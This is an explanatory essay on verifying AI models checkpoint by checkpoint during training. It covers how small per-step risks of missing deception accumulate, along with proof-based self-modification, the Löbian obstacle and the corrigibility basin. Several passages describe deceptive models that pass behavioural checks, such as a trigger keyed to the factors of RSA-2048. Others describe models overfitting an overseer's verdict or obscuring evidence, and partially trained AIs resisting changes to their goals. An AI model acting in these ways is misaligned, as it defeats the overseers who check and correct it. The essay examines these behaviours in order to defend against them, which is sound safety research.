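# How small verification errors add up over the checkpoints of a long training run

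## Checking every checkpoint, and the arithmetic of many small risks

Acceptability verification is a proposal from AI safety research for establishing that a trained AI system is fit to use. Developers would start from a model they already know to be acceptable, inspect it repeatedly as training makes it more capable, and continue only while it passes. If no stretch of training can make an acceptable model unacceptable without developers detecting the change in an inspection, the finished model must be acceptable too. This argument is a form of mathematical induction, which can run to any number of steps because each step is certain. But inspections of AI models are fallible, and a long training run may contain thousands of them, so a small chance of error at each one can add up to a large chance of at least one error.

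A large language model is a neural network, a fixed pattern of arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by gradient descent. In each update, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from a target, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces this error. A training run repeats this many thousands of times. At intervals the program saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. Engineers keep checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a hardware fault, but each one is also a complete working model that an inspector can run, test and examine internally. A check is any test, audit or inspection that passes or rejects a checkpoint, and the overseer is the person or system that carries it out.

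### Why inspect a model before it is finished

Examining the finished model once takes less work than checking every checkpoint. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) considered a version of this plan in which people study the trained model with transparency tools (methods for working out what a network computes internally) and start over if they find something wrong. He thought this could plausibly catch a model that had learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal, but was unlikely to catch a deceptive one.

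Hubinger uses "deceptive" to mean more than able to lie. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, a 2022 post, he reserves the word for a model that looks well aligned because it understands something about its own training process and is playing along. Behavioural tests may never expose such a model. Another of his posts, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives an example from Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well on every input except one containing those primes. No tester can write that input without factoring the number, but the factors may well be published while the model is in use. A simpler signal, such as the date, might work nearly as well.

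Looking inside the network avoids this difficulty but raises another. The tech tree post argues that a deceptive model would not need to know which tools the inspectors have. It could follow a general policy, such as acting aligned until something very strange happens and only then reconsidering, which would leave the tools little to find in the meantime. If inspectors did find deception and trained against it, they would have no reason to believe it had gone rather than become undetectable.

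Hubinger set out the alternative in *Acceptability Verification: A Research Agenda*, which he wrote around 2020 and never finished. It appeared in 2022 with a notice that his views had since shifted. The scheme starts with a relatively dumb but non-deceptive model and scales it up, selecting at each point against any model that is not demonstrably acceptable to an overseer with transparency tools. Hubinger did not expect the tools to work on a deceptive model. He hoped they would never have to, because a model would become unacceptable in some more visible way before it became deceptive, and training could then correct it.

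Hubinger's leading candidate for the visible property was myopia. As the 2020 overview defines it, a myopic model chooses its output by some fixed standard, such as closeness to what a human would have said, while a non-myopic model chooses its output for the consequences. In the kind of deception Hubinger fears, a model behaves well now so that it can escape modification and act differently later. A myopic model has no reason to do this, so on this account a model loses its myopia before it becomes deceptive, and an overseer can look for that loss.

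The tech tree post calls this precursor checking and says that the precursor must be necessary for the bad behaviour. If a model can become deceptive without developing the precursor, the conclusion can be false even if every check works perfectly. Checking for myopia may fail in this way, since a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave as though its horizon were long.

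"Acceptable" therefore means having the property the checks are meant to establish. That property might be the absence of deception or, as in Hubinger's scheme, something stricter that rules deception out. Christiano had set two conditions for any such property. A model that always has it and performs well on average must be good enough, and insisting on it must not make a hard problem much harder. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) added that an overseer must be able to verify the property without great difficulty and that training must be able to find models that have it.

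The inductive scheme is attractive because its checks have to do much less. An inspector of finished models needs tools that work on any model, including one built to fool them. The post on relaxed adversarial training points out that the inductive scheme's guarantee has to hold only for models that training could actually reach from where it started. An older version of the model, which the developers already trust, can even help with the checking, provided that the checks are close enough together that the newer version cannot learn to deceive it between them. The 2020 overview likewise says that periodic oversight has to be frequent enough to catch deception as it first appears, because a model that has become deceptive may start to obscure the evidence.

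AI companies already supervise training in a looser sense than the inductive argument requires. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards across all stages of training, and that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it did so. The inductive argument requires a verdict on every checkpoint and a reason to trust each favourable one.

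### The induction, and how a step fails

The argument has two premises. One is that the first checkpoint is acceptable, which can be assumed because a small or barely trained network has learned nothing about its training that it could exploit. The other, the inductive step, is that if one checkpoint is acceptable and the next one passes its check, the next one is acceptable too. Applying this step N times, where N is the number of checkpoints checked in the run, shows that the final model is acceptable.

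For an inductive step to fail, two things have to happen together. Training must turn an acceptable model into an unacceptable one, and the check must then pass it. The probability of the first event is the arrival rate, c. It applies to the whole stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next, which may contain many updates. The probability that a check passes an unacceptable checkpoint is the miss rate, m. In the simplest case the per-step failure probability, ε, is their product:

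ε = c × m

If the check rejects the checkpoint, that doesn't make the inductive step false. The developers can abandon the run, or go back to the last checkpoint that passed and resume training from there. If they go back, each repeated check also counts toward N.

Both rates are hard to estimate. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". If he is right, training at present levels of capability does not usually produce a misaligned model, which is some evidence against a very high c. We can infer little from this about the rate per step, and less about the more capable models for which he devised the scheme.

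Ordinary tests do miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in novel ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI suspended access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. There is no suggestion that the model had set out to pass the tests. One episode does not yield a miss rate, but it does show that tests can miss a failure without any deceit by the model, simply because nobody had thought to test for that kind of failure.

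The miss rate can also change during a run. Hubinger's agenda would build the overseer's verdict into the loss function, the quantity that training reduces, so that training pushes the model towards passing. In the 2020 overview he warned that a model may then overfit the verdict and learn to pass without having the property. A check that missed one unacceptable model in ten at first could miss a larger share once training has optimised against it.

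A check can also reject an acceptable checkpoint, and the false alarm rate, f, is the probability that it does. This rate does not appear in ε, because rejecting a good model does not let a bad one through. An overseer can therefore always reduce m by rejecting more readily, but doing so takes more time and computing. Suppose that f is 1%, that c is 1 in 1,000, and that the check catches nine unacceptable changes out of ten. Over 10,000 checks of models trained from acceptable predecessors, the overseer would raise about 100 false alarms and 9 true ones. Someone would have to investigate all 109 or discard the work that led to them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI handles a related problem in its monitoring by stopping a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

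### Multiplying the steps

The probability that the whole argument goes through follows from the definition of conditional probability. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given that the first has happened. Write H_1 for the event that the first inductive step holds, H_2 for the event that the second holds, and so on. Then

P(H_1 and H_2) = P(H_1) × P(H_2 given H_1)

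and adding a third step multiplies the result by P(H_3 given H_1 and H_2). Let ε_t be the probability that step t fails given that all the earlier steps held. Each new factor is then 1 − ε_t, and for the run as a whole

P(all N steps hold) = (1 − ε_1) × (1 − ε_2) × … × (1 − ε_N)

This is the chain rule of probability. It is exact even when failures at different steps are dependent, because the conditional probabilities already account for the dependence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the overseer's software has a fault that makes both steps of a two-step run fail, and that neither step fails without the fault. Then ε_1 is 10%. If the first step held, the software must be sound, so ε_2 is zero. The product is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is the correct probability that both steps hold. Using 10% for both steps would ignore the condition and wrongly give 0.81.

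If every ε_t has the same value ε, the product becomes (1 − ε)^N. The risk over the run, meaning the probability that an unacceptable checkpoint is passed at least once, is what remains:

risk over the run = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

A simpler upper bound on the risk over the run is the sum of all the ε_t, which is Nε when the rate is constant. Any run that goes wrong has a first failure, and the probability that it occurs at step t is at most ε_t, because all the earlier steps must hold and then step t must fail. This bound doesn't require independence either. It is nearly exact when Nε is small: the true risk is 9.5% at Nε = 0.1 and 0.995% at 0.01. For larger values the bound overstates the risk, and once Nε reaches 1 it gives no information.

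If a run has 10,000 checkpoints, an arrival rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss rate of 10%, each step fails with probability ε = 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000, making each step 99.99% reliable. These figures are illustrative, and no laboratory has measured them. The risk of at least one failure over the run is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. It passes 1% after about 100 checks, 10% after about 1,050 and 50% after about 6,900. On average, 10,000 stretches of training that each begin from an acceptable model would produce ten unacceptable changes, of which the checks would catch nine and miss one. When the average number missed is one, the chance of missing none is about 37%.

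The checks still reduce the risk considerably in this example. Without them, the probability of at least one unacceptable change in 10,000 steps would be 99.995%.

A constant rate is a simplifying assumption. The post on relaxed adversarial training makes it for a related problem, the chance that a model which behaved acceptably throughout training misbehaves at some point in deployment, and warns that it would be hard to guarantee if the model were actively looking for differences between training and deployment. Over a training run, ε_t probably varies too, since an early checkpoint may be too weak to deceive anybody and a late one may not be. When the individual rates are low, though, the total risk depends almost entirely on their sum, and how they are spread across steps has little effect on it. If 9,900 of the 10,000 steps carried no risk and the other 100 carried 1% each, the sum would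 again be 1 and the risk over the run would again be 63%. Unless a developer could identify those 100 steps beforehand and concentrate inspections on them, they would have to treat every step as though it might be one of them.

### The reliability that each step needs

The same formula, solved for ε, gives the per-step failure probability that a developer can afford for a chosen risk over the run.

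| Checkpoints checked (N) | ε for a 10% risk over the run | ε for a 1% risk over the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 9,500) | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 99,500) |
| 10,000 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 95,000) | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 995,000) |
| 100,000 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 950,000) | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 9.9 million) |

Ten times as many checkpoints require an ε about ten times smaller, and so does a tenfold cut in the acceptable risk. Each column compares longer and shorter runs made of similar steps. The columns don't show the effect of dividing one run into finer steps, which changes c as well as N.

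These figures are for ε, the product of the arrival rate and the miss rate, so the miss rate itself can be higher. At 10,000 checkpoints and an arrival rate of 1 in 1,000, a 10% risk over the run allows a miss rate of about 1%, and a 1% risk allows about 0.1%. The check would have to catch 99% or 99.9% of unacceptable checkpoints, compared with 90% in the running example. The developer could instead keep m at 10% and make unacceptable changes rarer, in which case a 10% risk requires an arrival rate of about 1 in 9,500. Because the risk depends on the two rates only through their product, improving one can make up for a weakness in the other, as long as neither estimate is badly wrong.

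### Risk over the run and risk at the end

The 63% is the probability that an unacceptable checkpoint passed its check somewhere in the run, so that the chain of reasoning contains a false step. A user of the finished system wants to know a slightly different probability, that the final, passed model is unacceptable. In a run that ends only with a passed model, this second probability can't be larger than the first, because an unacceptable final model that passed is also an unacceptable checkpoint that passed. It can be much smaller, because later training might happen to undo the change or a later check might find what an earlier one missed.

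How much smaller the risk is depends on how a missed change affects later checks. If each later check had an independent 90% chance of noticing the problem, the change would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past five of them, and only a change from the last few checkpoints would be likely to reach the finished model. If the change made the model deceptive and skilled enough to pass every later check, the risk at the end would be the full 63%. Hubinger's case for checking early depends on the second possibility. An overseer that misses problems only by chance is much closer to the first.

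The risk over the whole run still matters even if the risk at the end is low. Developers use models internally before training is complete, and an unacceptable model could do damage in that time. If an earlier checkpoint helps inspect later ones, as in the post on relaxed adversarial training, a wrongly passed checkpoint may also become an overseer. The miss rate for the rest of the run would then depend on a model that should have failed.

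## The view that per-step risk must be almost eliminated

When an AI system rewrites its own program, the current version decides whether the next one is acceptable. If it accepts a faulty version, that version makes the next decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), was writing about this case more than a decade before Hubinger drafted his agenda. He concluded that making each modification fairly safe would achieve nothing, because there would be so many of them, and that the chance of a fatal error at each one had to be close to zero.

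### A billion modifications

Yudkowsky gave a numerical version of the argument around 2012, in an online discussion of the Singularity Institute's plans. If an AI modifies itself a billion times, and each modification has a "conditionally independent" chance of warping its goals, he wrote, any such chance adds up to nearly 1. At one in a million per modification, there would be a thousand such errors on average, and the chance of avoiding all of them would be less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. At one in a billion, the risk would be 63%, as in the example of 10,000 checkpoints. To reduce the risk to 1%, the per-step chance would have to be about 1 in 100 billion.

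The word "conditionally" matters here. Some causes of failure are common to every modification, such as a mistake in the theory behind the whole design. Let s be the probability that everything the modifications have in common is sound. Given that it is sound, each modification may still carry some chance of error of its own, however the earlier ones turned out. Call that leftover chance δ. If an unsound foundation always leads to failure, then

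P(no failure in N steps) = s × (1 − δ)^N

Only the second factor shrinks as N grows. With s at 90% and δ at zero, the total risk is 10%, however many steps there are. With s still at 90% and δ at 1 in 10,000, the risk over 10,000 steps rises to 67%. Yudkowsky demanded that designers eliminate δ, but he said that doing so would not make a system 100% safe, since they could still be wrong about the foundation.

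He also thought that vague estimates hide the problem. A designer who is content to give a loosely specified safety scheme a 40% chance of working will never examine it closely enough to discover that the real chance is near zero. In terms of the formula, this designer has guessed s without considering δ.

One participant in the discussion objected that the failures cannot be independent, because a design either contains a flaw that distorts its modifications or it doesn't. That is true, but the formula allows for it, because the per-step rate is how often a flaw shared by all the steps spoils a modification. The same participant noted that ten clean modifications are good evidence against a flaw that spoils them often, but little evidence against one that does so rarely. A flaw that spoils half of all modifications has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying hidden for ten steps, while one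 that spoils one in a million would almost certainly stay hidden.

### Why mathematical proof was the model

Yudkowsky's candidate for a method without a per-step risk came from computer engineering. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky considers an AI that tries to keep its goals but might make a mistake while modifying itself. He compares this with how engineers avoid mistakes in a chip with 155 million transistors that they cannot patch once it has left the factory. The comparison already appears in a draft of the chapter from August 2006.

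They use formal proof and divide the work three ways. A person chooses the next intermediate result to establish, a complex program searches for a formal proof of it, and a simple program, the verifier, checks every step of that proof. People cannot do the checking because they are too likely to miss an error in a proof of ten billion steps. The search programs of the time also needed a person to guide them, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

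Yudkowsky wrote that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. Each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a verifier that applies the rules correctly is as reliable at the last step as at the first. He suggested that one way an advanced AI's goals might stay stable is for it to combine inventive design with this kind of verification when it changes its own code, but he did not develop the idea in the chapter.

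*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the link to accumulating risk explicit. Proofs are "as strong as their axioms", and if the axioms are true, they have no significant independent chance of failure at each step. A designer who relies on proof therefore takes the risk once, when choosing the axioms. In the formula, s becomes the probability that the axioms are true, and δ is close to zero. Yudkowsky rejects statistical testing for modifications that could end in catastrophe, and says the aim is not a feeling of absolute safety.

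Axioms can be wrong, and so can proofs that only people have checked. In a discussion of the institute's plans, a cryptography researcher recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. A mechanical verifier would guard against errors in reasoning, but not against axioms that misdescribe the goal or the machine.

Another participant worried that a single flipped bit in memory could change what the AI was trying to do. Such a random fault can occur at any modification, independently of the others, so it belongs to δ, and no proof about the software can rule it out. The 2013 post relies on a computer chip being a highly deterministic environment. That is reasonable for most purposes, but over a billion modifications the hardware would also have to keep the chance of such a fault to about 1 in 100 billion per modification.

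### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

The post announced a draft paper on research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, refined at two MIRI workshops with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. The paper considers an agent that approves the construction of a very similar agent, which approves another in turn. Such agents "tile" because their pattern of decision-making, which must include their goals, repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the central question as how the original agent can trust the later ones to keep goals similar to its own.

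Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can work out that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that those actions will be safe, it also needs the premise that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

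Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents the agent from proving that premise in general. The theorem applies to any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So an agent that reasons in T cannot use this direct route to approve a successor that also reasons in T, even if the successor is perfectly safe, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

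One simple repair is to give each successor a weaker system, which its predecessor can prove trustworthy. This works if the number of generations is fixed in advance, but an open-ended series of agents would eventually run out of weaker systems. The paper demonstrates other technical ways around the obstacle for agents that use logic in deterministic environments. Its abstract describes the extension to probability as very crude and leaves open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it reasons with probabilities, as any realistic AI would have to.

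Yudkowsky conceded that the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and in the comments he said he was not claiming the obstacle would block AI. He defended the work as a first step, arguing that someone who cannot say how a machine with infinite computing power would play perfect chess is too confused about chess to build a program that plays well with limited power. At least one machine learning researcher in the thread doubted both that an AI would need to prove its modifications safe and that it could.

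Because of the obstacle, reliable verification is not enough for a chain of checks. Even if every proof in the chain is correct, the first agent may have no grounds for trusting the last, because the first agent's reason for trusting its successor must also cover the successor's judgement.

### Risks that shrink along the way

The argument for near certainty assumes that the risk per step doesn't fall away quickly. A participant in the discussion of the 2013 post pointed out that it might. Suppose the first modification has a 0.01 chance of critical failure, the second 0.001, the third 0.0001, and so on. The chances form a geometric series, whose sum is

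0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.1) = 0.0111…

The total risk can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, so it stays below 0.0112 however many modifications follow, and the early risks don't have to be tiny.

In an endless series of steps, the system has some chance of never failing only if the risks have a finite sum and none of them is a certainty. Risks that keep falling can still have an infinite sum. If the chance of failure at step t were 0.01 divided by t, the sum would grow without limit and failure would eventually be certain. The chance of at least one failure would grow very slowly, though, reaching about 9% after 10,000 steps and 19% after a billion. A training run is finite, so a developer only needs the risks to have a small sum over the steps in that run.

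The table applies this to the running example, in which ε starts at 1 in 10,000.

| How ε changes during the run | Risk over 10,000 checkpoints | Risk if the run never ended |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 63% | 100% |
| Halves every 2,500 checkpoints | 37% | 39% |
| Halves every 1,000 checkpoints | 18% | 18% |
| Doubles every 2,500 checkpoints | 98% | 100% |

If ε halves every 1,000 checkpoints, about half of the summed risk falls in the first 1,000, and extending the run past 10,000 adds almost nothing. ε can fall like this only if the arrival rate or the miss rate falls. Developers commonly make smaller updates towards the end of training, which might lower the arrival rate because less changes between checkpoints. The miss rate would fall if the overseer's tools improved faster than the models became harder to inspect, perhaps with help from earlier checkpoints the developers had good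 reason to trust.

But ε may also rise as models become able to deceive and training makes the check less reliable. A miss rate that climbed from 10% to 80% over the run would be enough to produce the doubling in the last row of the table, with the arrival rate unchanged.

The participants in the 2013 thread disagreed on the same point. One asked what could make a self-modifying AI's chances of failure drop. He thought outside help might, if people or lesser AIs had solved many of its problems in the meantime, but he found both the amount of help and the time required implausible. The participant who had proposed the series replied that the Chinese economy stagnated for a long time and then came much closer to steady growth, and that he would expect AI to become more stable in a similar way. This analogy doesn't explain how an AI's goals would become more secure. Another reply proposed martingales,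 random processes whose steps towards and away from failure balance on average, so that the total risk can stay bounded even though every step is uncertain.

In the earlier discussion of the institute's plans, somebody had suggested that an AI could use its growing computing power to make each modification more secure than the last. He added that the AI would have to get this policy from somewhere, and that it might just as well accept a fixed 1 in 10 billion chance of error per modification and save the computing power for other things. He thought this would be fatal, because the total risk would be only about 10% over a billion modifications but would reach 63% over ten billion.

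### Bugs that later versions could fix

Another objection in the discussion of the institute's plans was that errors need not last. If the original designers fail to solve a problem, the fourth or tenth generation of the system might solve it. This critic said that nobody can simply assume a bug will survive a billion rounds of modification without anyone discovering and fixing it.

The reply was that the bug's location matters. If it is in the part of the program that judges proposed modifications, the AI may have no way to find it. The bug might make the AI confuse sound code with faulty code, and further modifications could then add more bugs. Michael Wilson, then research director of Bitphase AI, described the same difficulty in a mailing-list message. He wrote that flaws in the original theory are likely to carry the AI's goals away from anything people want unless the AI corrects them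 quickly, and that fixing the flaws requires an accurate description of what the theory was supposed to achieve. Wilson thought this was a serious problem for probabilistic methods, though developers could take steps to reduce it. He preferred provable safety where it was available, with many layers of redundancy.

The critic answered that a small chance of error per step does not make failure nearly certain, though he had never claimed that success was inevitable. A half-finished system might cope despite its flaws and repair itself as it grew smarter and learned more about its intended purpose. His opponent then distinguished errors of competence from errors of purpose. An AI that plans badly will tend to notice and improve, because bad planning defeats whatever goal it has, but an AI with the wrong goal has no such reason to change it. It could learn what its designers intended, just as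 it could learn the mass of the Moon, without changing what it pursues.

The critic is right about the arithmetic. Yudkowsky's calculation gives the chance that at least one error occurs during the run. This equals the chance that an error remains at the end only if errors are irrecoverable, meaning that no later check can find or undo them. Such an error puts the system in what probability theorists call an absorbing state, one that a process never leaves. Yudkowsky was concerned with warped goals in a system that approves its own changes, where there is good reason to expect errors to persist. If some errors can be repaired, only the rest accumulate in this way. In the example of 10,000 checkpoints, if one missed change in ten were irrecoverable, the chance of at least one irrecoverable change would be about 10% instead of 63%.

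### From self-modification to gradient descent

Training by gradient descent resembles self-modification in some respects. It takes many steps, and each starts from the result of the previous one, so a missed change can pass from one checkpoint to the next. One researcher in the 2013 thread went further and called any form of learning a type of self-modification. Developers also have no proof to rely on, because they cannot write down "not deceptive" as a mathematical condition on billions of parameters, let alone prove that every update preserves it.

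Hubinger's scheme assumes that a model always loses its myopia before it becomes deceptive, which is the closest the scheme comes to an axiom. If the assumption is true, it holds at every checkpoint, so the developers risk being wrong about it only once. But they must still detect the loss of myopia whenever it happens, and that check can fail at any step. A verifier in a proof-based design could apply the axioms almost without error, whereas Hubinger's scheme relies on an inspection with a 10% miss rate. The scheme therefore keeps the per-step risk that Yudkowsky wanted to remove.

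However, the two cases differ in who judges each step. A self-modifying AI approves its own changes, so an error in its judgement can lead it to approve changes that preserve the error. In gradient descent, a fixed and fairly simple program calculates the updates, and an overseer outside the network inspects the result. If the network changes for the worse, the overseer does not automatically change with it. The Löbian obstacle also does not apply directly to a human inspector, who isn't trying to approve a copy of himself by proof. The overseer is less independent if earlier checkpoints help inspect later ones, or if the model understands its training well enough to influence the verdict.

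Developers can also return to a saved checkpoint, whereas a chip can't be repaired once it has left the factory. Yudkowsky would not have considered this sufficient. In the discussion of the institute's plans, he accepted automatic tripwires and human monitoring as fallbacks because they might reveal an unsafe design while there was still time to abandon it. But he objected to people who would detect a problem, correct it and declare the AI back on track. He argued that an alarm may be evidence that the whole approach is wrong, in which case the corrected attempt would still rely on the same unsound approach.

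Rare failures also matter in deployment, where a model that goes badly wrong on one request in ten million will do so about 100 times in a billion requests. But these failures all come from a single set of parameters, and one bad answer does not usually change the model that gives the next. Counting them measures how often that model fails in use, not how often a stretch of training turns an acceptable model into an unacceptable one or how often a check would miss the change.

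Training also has far fewer steps than Yudkowsky's example. To keep the total risk at 10% over a billion modifications, each can have at most about a 1 in 9.5 billion chance of failing. Over 10,000 checkpoints, the limit is about 1 in 95,000, which is about 100,000 times less strict and only about ten times lower than the rate assumed in the running example. Developers might reach it with better inspections and more careful training, without anything close to proof. The limit would still be hard to meet if ε rises as models become more capable, and Yudkowsky's argument applies fully wherever a missed change leaves a model that will neither correct itself nor fail a later check.

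## The view that an approximately acceptable model corrects its own drift

Yudkowsky's calculation for a billion modifications assumes each error is permanent. Paul Christiano thinks the right kind of AI would help remove its own errors, so it could pass through many imperfect steps and still end up roughly where its developers wanted. In his 2017 post *Corrigibility*, Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. He claims a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible over time.

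### Successors that improve on their makers

Christiano says most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a distorted version of what its overseer wants, the distortion passes to the next generation and may grow. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even where it is wrong about what they are. For this, it only has to know that the overseer would want its mistakes corrected, not what the mistakes are.

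Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, which in dynamical systems is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end state. He contrasts an AI on a balance beam, which could fall off at any moment, with one walking along the floor of a ravine, which stays on course unless something throws it into a different part of the landscape.

An AI would be outside the basin if it accepted correction only because this served its long-term goals, which happened to match the overseer's. Christiano thinks a slight difference in those goals would make the two adversaries. His candidate for an AI inside the basin is an "act-based" agent, which follows the overseer's short-term preferences, including that it switch off when told to and not mislead anyone. He argues that an AI can predict these two preferences without a very accurate model of a person, and that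 its predictions will improve as it becomes more capable.

A half-trained model may not have goals of this kind. Rubi Hudson points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) that many partially learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them. Hudson proposes having the AI choose actions by the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent updates without losing any reward, and pursue this target myopically. Actually preventing an update then gains it nothing. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small simulated worlds and in language models that received the goal through a prompt. These experiments concern whether a model accepts correction at a given time, which is much easier to test than whether it would still do so after 10,000 stretches of training.

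The basin is useful to the inductive argument because it provides an invariant, a property that every step preserves. Christiano had wanted the invariant to be "benign", meaning that an AI acts in accordance with its users' preferences, but a model can be slightly more or less benign, and many slight losses could add up. He came to think that he should have argued for corrigibility instead, because an AI will keep trying to correct and manage a drift in its values unless the drift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility. A developer can then ignore small deviations and count only the events that push a model out of the basin.

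In the running example, this would lower the rate at which unacceptable changes arrive. If nine in ten of the changes counted as unacceptable were small deviations that the model would help reverse, the risk over the run would again fall from 63% to about 10%. The remaining failures would accumulate as before.

Christiano conceded that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly knock it off course, so developers would have to design agents whose likely successors stay on course. He also granted that an AI that learns corrigible reasoning can fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that corrigibility does not protect it against such failures. He called the argument "not at all formal".

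### A score that never falls on average

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had proposed a more formal approach using martingales in the 2013 discussion of tiling agents. Benja Fallenstein, another participant, worked out what this could guarantee.

Fallenstein imagined the leader of a civilisation that controls some fraction of the universe's resources and loses for ever if that fraction reaches zero. For an AI, the fraction becomes a quality score, X, between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which there is no return. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the expected score after the next step is at least as high as the present score. (A process like this is a submartingale, as Steinhardt noted.) Then for any number of steps T,

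P(X_T > 0) ≥ E[X_T] ≥ X_0

where E[X_T] is the average score after T steps, taken over everything that might happen. The second inequality holds because the score never falls in expectation. The first holds because no score exceeds 1: if the score is above zero in 80% of cases, its average can't be more than 0.8. And since a score that reaches 0 stays there, X_T can be above 0 only if the system has never failed.

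The right-hand side does not depend on the number of steps, so an AI that starts at 0.95 has at most a 5% chance of ever failing, whether it goes through ten thousand steps or a billion.

This is consistent with the arithmetic of accumulating risks, because Fallenstein's condition can hold over a long run only if the risks shrink. Each chance of falling to 0 must be offset by a chance of improvement, and a score capped at 1 eventually has no room left to improve. With a constant failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of survival drops below 95% after 513 steps, so a score that started at 0.95 could not satisfy the condition for longer than that.

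Fallenstein immediately noted that the result seemed mostly to restate the goal, a positive probability of never failing, without saying how to achieve it. Steinhardt replied that the restatement was useful because it suggested a rule for action. An AI could weigh each risk against the information it expected to gain, since that information would reduce later risks. Its designers might define a single quantity that combined the danger to humanity with the AI's uncertainty about the world and human wishes, and forbid any action that would increase it in expectation. The expectation would have to come from well-calibrated probabilities.

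Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees would come from. He thought testing could supply them only if the cases were independent and drawn from the same distribution, because any change of context would break the guarantee. Steinhardt pointed out that some statistical tests don't need that assumption. Nobody in the exchange said how to measure the score.

By Christiano's argument, such a score might hold steady or rise because the model's repairs would outweigh the damage from training. Whether the repairs outweigh the damage depends on the kind of damage.

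### Random drift and steady pressure

Suppose a single number, x, measures how far a model has moved from full corrigibility, on an arbitrary scale. Each step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, equally likely to go either way. If nothing corrects the drift, the noise still partly cancels, so the standard deviation of x grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

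Now let the model correct a fraction k of its deviation at each step. Then

x_(t+1) = (1 − k) × x_t + b + noise

where b is a constant push in one direction, for the moment zero. If k is 1%, each step adds 0.0001 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and the correction removes about 2% of the variance already there. These balance when the variance is about 0.005, which is a standard deviation of 0.07. A longer run does not increase it.

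If training adds a constant push of 0.005 at every step, x rises until the 1% correction removes as much as the push adds, which happens at an average of 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5.

| After 10,000 steps | Noise only | Noise and a push of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Average 0, standard deviation 1 | Average 50, standard deviation 1 |
| 1% of the deviation corrected at each step | Average 0, standard deviation 0.07 | Average 0.5, standard deviation 0.07 |

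The push is only half the size of the typical random movement in one step, so it would be hard to spot by comparing neighbouring checkpoints. But it moves the model seven times as far as the noise does, because successive pushes never cancel. It is also harder to contain, since making the correction four times weaker would double the spread from noise but quadruple the displacement from the push.

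A real basin has an edge, beyond which the model stops correcting itself. If the edge is at 0.4, the noise follows a bell curve and there is no push, the chance that the model crosses the edge at any time in 10,000 steps is less than 1 in 5,000. With the push, the average reaches 0.4 after about 160 steps, and the model is almost certain to leave the basin. The push then carries it further, unopposed.

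Self-correction can therefore protect a long run from random drift but be far too weak to counter a steady pressure from training. To keep its average deviation at 0.1 under the same pressure, the model would have to correct 5% of its deviation at every step. Such a pressure could arise whenever training rewards something that conflicts with corrigibility, for example if raters consistently prefer reassuring reports to accurate ones.

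### The conjunction of a million things

The model above can drift in only one direction. In 2020 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that the number of possible directions is a reason to doubt the basin, because an AI's goals might shift in a million different ways as it learns and reflects. For corrigibility to be stable, the AI must detect and correct every kind of shift, and each additional kind makes this less likely.

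One commenter answered with a joke proof that valleys don't exist. The lowest point of a valley must be lower than its surroundings in infinitely many directions, and that many conditions can hardly all be true. They are all true of real valleys because the same geology shaped every side. Byrnes replied that valleys do exist, but a point chosen by random longitude and latitude is unlikely to be at the bottom of one. Developers want the AI to settle at a particular point that they chose for their own reasons.

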